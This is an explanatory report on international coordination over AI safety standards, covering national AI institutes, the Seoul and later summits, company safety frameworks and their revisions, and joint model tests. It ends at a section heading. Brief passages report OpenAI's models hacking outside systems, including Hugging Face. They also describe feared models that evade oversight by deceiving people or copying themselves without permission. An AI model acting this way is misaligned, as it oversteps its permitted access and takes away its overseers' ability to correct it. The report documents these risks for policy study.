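# How the United States, South Korea and other democracies coordinate on AI safety standards

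## What the governments coordinate and through which channels

Governments coordinate on AI safety standards by working together to test, regulate and protect the most capable AI systems. This work took its present form in 2023, when Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on the subject and governments set up the first AI institutes to evaluate advanced AI. The United States is the central member, and its usual partners are the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Singapore. People often call this group "allied" or "democratic", but both labels are loose. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, spoke of "the democratic world rallying together" in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). However, Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, includes Qatar and the United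 Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy.

### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition changes as the technology advances, and governments that need a fixed one have chosen different criteria. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), a rough measure of the model's power. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order provides for sharing the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments. Two partners may therefore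 differ over which models their cooperation covers, and one may not be able to see why because the test is classified.

Officials write most about the risk of misuse. A model that finds software flaws for the people defending a hospital's network will find the same flaws for an attacker. The American AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the institute's newest name. Testers often ask about "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST announced that a draft guide to measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Britain's list of misuses is longer and includes fraud and child sexual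 abuse, according to a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025).

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In February 2025 Kyle described this as a possibility to keep in view, citing the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. Since then OpenAI's models have hacked outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

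Governments also fear the theft of AI models. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without the developer's monitoring. Trump's June 2026 order makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and NIST (2026) lists protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's focus areas. Safety and commercial rivalry are hard to separate here, because the same security measures keep a dangerous tool from criminals and a valuable one from competitors. An ally may care more about keeping models from criminals than from America's competitors.

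### Why one country's rules fall short

A company can release a model in California and have users in Seoul and Berlin within the hour. The EU therefore applies its powers to any company that offers a general-purpose model in its market, wherever the company has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explained. This works on companies that want European customers but does much less about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The comparison covers only cyber skills, but if it holds more widely, even very strict rules for closed American models would delay the spread of a dangerous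 capability by around half a year.

Most of the leading developers are American, so other governments depend on Washington and on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In the autumn of 2026, UK AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked the companies to wait for American reviews.

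Separate testing also wastes effort. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin. If ten institutes each test the same model in their own way, they spend scarce staff and computing time on the same questions and produce scores that are hard to compare. Shared tools help with this, and evaluators in the United States and several national institutes outside the UK already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software.

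The governments still have different aims. According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". American officials therefore attend these meetings partly to limit foreign regulation. They can want the same measurements as their European colleagues and still disagree about what a company must do when the result is bad.

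### Three meanings of "standard"

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or manage something, which a standards body adopts. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a recent example, a programme for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own on a user's behalf. Technical standards bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them, but unfinished standards can then delay that law. In November 2025 the European Commission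 proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay, Christoph explains, would depend on whether the supporting standards were ready.

Testers use "standard" to mean an agreed way of measuring a model. The AI institutes produce most of these evaluation methods, separately and through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). In February 2026 the Network published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents as a preliminary consensus. The disputes over these methods are technical, but they affect how results are interpreted. For example, a score of 70 percent on a hundred questions is exact for those questions but only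 an estimate of how the model would do on similar ones. NIST has therefore recommended that evaluators use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results.

Politicians usually use "standard" to mean a rule of conduct, which may be a law or a voluntary commitment negotiated between governments and companies. Examples include the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. The two kinds of rule can overlap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they are meeting duties the AI Act imposes whether or not they sign. Christoph notes that Meta, the best-known company not to sign, can expect more requests for information as a result.

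For example, a legislature may require companies to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An AI institute works out the test, and a standards body may specify how the company should manage and record the result. Two governments can agree on the test even if only one of them legally requires the check, which is roughly the situation between the United States and the EU.

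### The national bodies and their powers

The Biden administration announced the American institute in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. That order left the legal definitions as they were, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

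CAISI cannot compel anyone and tests models under voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners in 2026, for tests before and after release. Its mandate covers unclassified evaluations. Under the June 2026 order, other agencies handle classified cyber testing, the NSA's director decides which models qualify, and NIST has only a consulting role. Foreign institutes that work with CAISI are therefore dealing with only one part of the American testing system, and perhaps not the most influential part.

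The US center is also small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The report also said that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It has evidently continued or resumed some publishing, since the draft guide on uplift came out under the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials were due to move to the White House. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

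UK AISI dates from November 2023 and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff and what it describes as "priority access" to leading models. Companies provide that access by agreement, so the institute's influence comes from being useful to them and to other governments.

Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body, with the Cabinet Office among the partners (EU-Japan Centre, 2024). The government's 2024 innovation strategy made it the country's central institution for AI safety (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute works on research, standards and evaluation methods, according to the OECD's entry on it, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), and on international cooperation, according to its own *National Status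 Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It is not a regulator. A draft government plan proposed doubling its staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). South Korea opened its own AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) in November 2024, inside a state-funded research institute.

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, is the only one of these bodies that can enforce a law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later. Christoph describes these powers as a sequence, in which the office can first demand documents and information (Article 91). If those are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model, with access that can include source code (Article 92). If it finds a breach or a serious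 systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). A company can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed 9 billion euros.

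How strictly the AI Office will enforce the rules is less clear. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies the "first tool of choice". Even so, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first enforcement test. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose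 models by 2030, and describes the current unit for the riskiest models as small.

### What the new names changed

Both the British and the American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, for somewhat different reasons. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its remit narrowed. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had promised that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, according to The Independent. Kyle wrote that the renamed institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that the focus had been on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise. The institute kept loss of control in its remit and has since published a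 large study of how AI models persuade people.

The American change in June went further. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's complaint that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Testing continued, but CAISI's tasks now include assessing rival countries' systems for hidden vulnerabilities and securing American "dominance" of international standards. Loss of control is not among its listed tasks, though its later guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation is closely related.

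### American policy from Biden to autumn 2026

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI the federal aim, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. The US Code notes on CustomsMobile show that Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and had his advisers review everything agencies had done under it. For the rest of that year, the government emphasized growth and exports. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists an AI Action Plan with nearly a hundred federal actions and an order to promote the sale abroad of "full-stack" American AI, the package from chips to applications. Security became a priority again in 2026. Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order rules out any licensing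 requirement. The September accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and leaves the companies to police themselves. Pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it, has remained formally voluntary under both presidents. But the government's interest has shifted from safety in general towards national security, and control has shifted from the Commerce Department towards the White House and the security agencies.

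### The channels

Governments coordinate through several channels, few of which create legal duties. Membership varies by channel. China takes part in the international standards bodies, the United Nations and some of the summits, but it is not in the Network or Pax Silica.

| Channel | Members | Binding? | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Varies by summit; some include China | No | Declarations and company pledges |
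| The Network, since November 2024 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | No | Shared evaluation practices and joint tests |
| Standards bodies (ISO, IEC; CEN and CENELEC in Europe) | National standards organisations | Only where a law or contract refers to the standard | Technical standards |
| Hiroshima AI Process, since 2023 | The G7, with a wider "Friends Group" | No | A code of conduct and a reporting framework for companies |
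| Agreements between pairs of governments | Two governments, such as the US and UK | Normally not | Memoranda of understanding and joint work |
| Pax Silica and export controls | The US and partners, including Qatar and the UAE | Export controls are national law; the grouping's declaration is not binding | Protection of chips, models and supply chains |
| United Nations forums | Nearly all states, including China | No | Scientific assessments and dialogue |

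## Summit declarations and the safety pledges of AI companies

A summit declaration is a political statement that governments endorse, not a treaty. The host usually drafts it, officials from the invited countries negotiate the wording, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. The text is not ratified by parliaments or enforced by courts, and diplomats choose verbs that reflect this. In the declaration they signed in Seoul, the leaders "affirm", "recognize" and "strive to promote", and the word "shall", which treaties use to impose a duty, does not appear. Company pledges made at a summit are also voluntary, but the companies make the promises and the governments announce them.

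### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain limited the first summit to 100 people from 30 countries. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration recognised an urgent need for cooperation and called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It did not specify what level of risk was unacceptable or what would happen to developers that declined testing. The summit's more tangible results were the British and American AI institutes and the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio later led.

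Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. The UK government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety*, from 2023, had already set out a more specific approach. It advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place. These steps became the core of the companies' pledges in Seoul.

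### What governments signed in Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments signed three texts there, and the companies made their pledges in a separate document.

The leaders' Seoul Declaration has eleven signatories: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China did not sign, though it signed the earlier Bletchley declaration and the later Paris one, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation. The Australian government published the full text as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and asked for "interoperability" between national rules, meaning that the rules should work together but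 need not be identical. They endorsed the G7's code of conduct for developers but only "note[d]" the companies' new pledges.

The same eleven signed an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The most practical of the government texts, it lists possible joint work, such as sharing information about what models can do, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations. Nearly every item is qualified by "may" or "where appropriate". The annex ends with an "ambition" to develop an international network, and the Network followed six months later.

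On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The signatories included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, so the group was not limited to democracies. China again did not sign. The ministers said severe risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this plan as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds.

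### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were modeled on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), and the others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, the UAE's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu AI. Just before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

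The central promise was to publish a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, lists the steps in order.

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should take account of outside evaluations, again as appropriate.
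2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are. An outsider should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. It says in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
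5. It publishes the framework before the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025, and reports publicly on how it is carrying the framework out. It may hold back details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

A company might set its threshold for intolerable risk at a model that gives a person with basic laboratory training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. If tests suggest that a new model can do this, the company can add filters, restrict who may use the model and test again. If determined testers can still get that help, the company has promised not to release the model. Crossing the threshold therefore does not automatically stop a project. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and governments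 have a say only where the company finds it appropriate.

The signatories also reserved the right to "evolve" their approach to all of these steps, provided they explained the changes publicly. This flexibility was reasonable in a young science, but it also applies to their promise to stop.

### Paris, February 2025

The French organisers shifted the third summit's focus to adoption and investment. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed the closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* lists the summit's concrete results as a platform for public-interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The official documents barely mentioned safety. The thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then were missing, and none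 of the companies used the summit to present the framework it had promised in Seoul.

China signed the declaration, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly thought it had too much on multilateral governance, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that hasty regulation could kill the industry. A text with stronger safety demands might have won over the British but would probably have pushed the Americans further away.

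### New Delhi, February 2026, and the next summit

India hosted the fourth summit, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had listed for 19 and 20 February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, this time including both the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as China. The declaration focuses on access to AI, skills and economic benefits. It relies on voluntary initiatives and sets no risk thresholds or testing requirements. The United States still rejected global governance of AI, as Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit. Several developers made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but these covered data on how people use AI and testing in more languages, not dangerous capabilities. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

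### How far the companies complied

The pledge to publish a safety policy is the easiest to check. Twelve of the twenty signatories did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the American evaluation organisation METR keeps, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight because it also counts Samsung and IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices. The companies that did not publish include all three Chinese signatories and France's best-known developer, Mistral AI, so the failure was not confined to companies outside democracies.

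A company can also publish a document without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the original sixteen soon after the deadline and concluded that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted the results. The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, while South Korea's Naver scored 10 and Cohere 8. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, which suggests that companies could make stronger pledges.

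In the Seoul text, the companies agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model crosses a threshold, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. In most of the frameworks, the companies also hedged on pausing, with phrases such as "may consider". The median score on safeguards against loss-of-control risks was 6 percent.

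The scores show how little the frameworks bind companies, but they don't measure how much risk a company is taking, and a careful company with a terse framework will score badly. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. Stelling and her co-authors disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, helped write the framework of G42, which placed third.

Evidence on whether companies keep their pledges is harder to find. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied earlier pledges that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed almost the same eight practices, from adversarial testing to protecting model weights. The researchers split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. The average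 score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero in that study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models. The finding is still awkward for the governments involved, because the theft of model weights is one of the risks that worry them most and they had set up no way to check what the companies were doing about it. Outside reviews could help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names Anthropic and G42 as the most notable companies to have promised to commission them. Stelling and her co-authors point out that Anthropic's promise covered whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

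### How the frameworks changed afterwards

The companies have kept rewriting their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments in the same revisions. With these additions included, weakening accounts for just under half of all material changes.

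Zhu also examined whether companies' own accounts of their revisions made clear what had changed. For 64 percent of material changes they did not, and for 30 percent they gave no indication at all. Weakened commitments went unreported more often than strengthened ones. Language models did most of the coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no other person checked the work independently. The result on weakening is firmer than the result on disclosure, because the models' codes matched Zhu's closely on the direction of a change but much less on how clearly a company had disclosed it.

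The changes are easier to judge than the percentages. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. It also allowed itself, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. xAI replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with language about what it "may" do. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", which the AI institutes depend on, but the next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

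Anthropic made the most discussed change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The earlier policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place, even if its rivals continued, but Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic published long explanations of the new policy, and Stelling and her co-authors contrast it with companies that gave no reasons. However, Zhu found 86 material changes in the revision and judged that Anthropic's account did not clearly identify 58 of them, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

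The Seoul text does not settle whether Anthropic broke its word. It commits a company not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, and makes no exception for what competitors do. But it also allows a company's approach to evolve if the company gives reasons, which Anthropic did, so a government would have little basis for objecting. The argument for the change is also serious. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, it loses influence and the world may be no safer. A coordinated pledge was supposed to solve this problem, but it could not because eight signatories never published a framework, other important developers such as DeepSeek never signed, and nobody could verify what the rest were doing.

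### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a pact between the companies' chief executives and President Trump and lists its four points under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

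A White House task force is following up on the companies' safety pledges. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December it set dates with the six companies, which are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a date.

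The Dumfries House Principles followed within days. King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, with two months of negotiation afterward. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Under its ten principles, models should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. The principles also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse describes their legal force as unclear.

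| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drew it up | British and South Korean governments, with company frameworks as the model | The White House and the companies' chief executives | The Ditchley Foundation |
| Who signed | 16 companies from six countries, later 20 | Six American companies | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
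| Main promise | Publish risk thresholds, and stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | Internal controls and outside auditors | Ten general principles, including human control |
| Deadline | February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None reported |
| Penalty | None | None announced | None reported |

The accord addresses a gap in the Seoul commitments, because an auditor inside a company can see things that no reader of its framework can. But none of the accord's four points requires a company to name a risk it would refuse to take, so the auditors may end up checking each company against its own current policy. Zhu warns that an auditor who has only the latest version of a framework will accept every unreported change as the new baseline.

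It is also unclear who will judge the auditors' work. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) is the obvious federal body for the technical side, but its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

For allied governments, the bigger change is that the accord is between American companies and their own government. In Seoul, companies from six countries publicly made the same pledge through two governments. Britain or South Korea may benefit if the audits make models safer, but neither has a seat on the task force or a stated right to see the results.

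### Are democracies retreating from AI safety?

In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) argued this partly from the G7 leaders' 2025 AI statement, which does not contain the word "safety", although the G7 had launched a process largely about managing risk two years earlier. He found the same shift in the Paris summit, the renaming of the British and American institutes, and the European Commission's withdrawal of a proposed AI liability law. At the Munich Security Conference, a 2024 pledge by AI companies to protect elections expired without a replacement.

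Kraus thought the Trump administration was a major cause but not the only one. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, to protect Mistral. If commercial interest is the deeper cause, a different American president would not be enough to bring back the mood of the Bletchley summit. Kraus also acknowledged counter-examples, including joint testing by the AI institutes, but saw them as increasingly the exception.

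The declarations arguably mattered less than the safety frameworks that companies wrote. Three leading developers had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and twelve companies had them afterwards. The EU and California have since built law on the practice. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must keep a framework, send each update to the AI Office within five business days and explain how and why it changed. California has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Neither law would probably have taken this form if companies had not already been writing such documents.

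The reply is right about whether companies publish, but much weaker on what they publish. A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. In Zhu's figures, weakening made up 78 percent of the traced changes in revisions before California's law took effect and 72 percent afterwards. There were too few revisions in either period to tell whether the law has led companies to promise less, but the figures do show that companies were already weakening their frameworks before it took effect.

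Events in 2026 have also made part of Kraus's argument outdated, because governments are plainly worried about safety again. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the American administration, which had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, asked companies to hire auditors. In late November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for global cooperation because AI tools might escape human control. But the new American measures are so far national, and neither summit declaration since Seoul includes the shared thresholds that ministers promised there to work on. Each company still decides for itself how much risk is too much, though the EU and states such as California have begun to ask for its reasons.

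## The network of national AI institutes and its joint tests

To tell whether a company's model has crossed a risk threshold, a government needs a reliable way to measure what the model can do. Ten governments work on this problem together in the Network, which grew out of the annex to the Seoul Declaration. Its members have not changed since it began: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both on its own and through the EU, and Kenya is the only African member.

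### How the Network works

The members' mission statement calls the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". Each member sends staff from its AI institute or an equivalent office, such as the EU AI Office. They compare methods, test models together and publish advice. The Network cannot make a company hand over a model, and members don't have to follow its advice. The EU enforces its AI Act independently of the Network.

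The joint tests have mostly used open-weight models, which an institute can test without the developer's permission. The tests have therefore avoided the disputes over access to American models. This choice also makes them less useful to governments, because the most capable models are closed, and a government would want to know about those before the public can use them.

The American institute was the Network's first chair. Britain took over the organising work as Network Coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its main task in 2026 has been to turn the members' discussions into written guidance. Members usually meet beside a summit or a large research conference, where they can also talk to companies and academics. Their technical staff work together directly between meetings, and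 during the first joint test the American, British and Singaporean teams met every week.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists four areas in which the members agreed to cooperate: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The members also issued a joint statement that risk assessments should be, among other things, comprehensive, transparent and reproducible. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated material such as faked images and voices. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, a total of $7.2 million, which was the largest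 pledge listed.

The launch came two weeks after Donald Trump's election, when it was unclear whether the American institute, which chaired the Network, would survive. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) asked whether doubt about the institute and Britain's apparent reluctance to make testing compulsory would hamper the new cooperation. American involvement did shrink for a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced what each institute did in the Network's joint tests. In February 2025 the American institute's only recorded role was to comment on the cybersecurity analysis. In July 2025, a month after it became CAISI, it did not take part.

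CAISI hosted again in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. At that meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the members published the points they had agreed on in San Diego. They planned to meet again at the summit. In July 2026 they met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and they completed their first full guidance document at about the same time.

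### Three joint tests

The Network had published three joint exercises by October 2026.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Subject | Korea AISI's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | None by name |
| Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Reviewed and analysed the Korean answers; translated hacking tasks |
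| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity | Four main models, all anonymous | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks | Ran its own tests on seven models; checked English results; translated and reviewed Korean tasks; analysed hacking attempts |

The members ran each joint test to learn how to test models, and they warned readers not to judge the models by their scores. The pilot even used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that the institutes knew were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

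### The pilot and its disagreements

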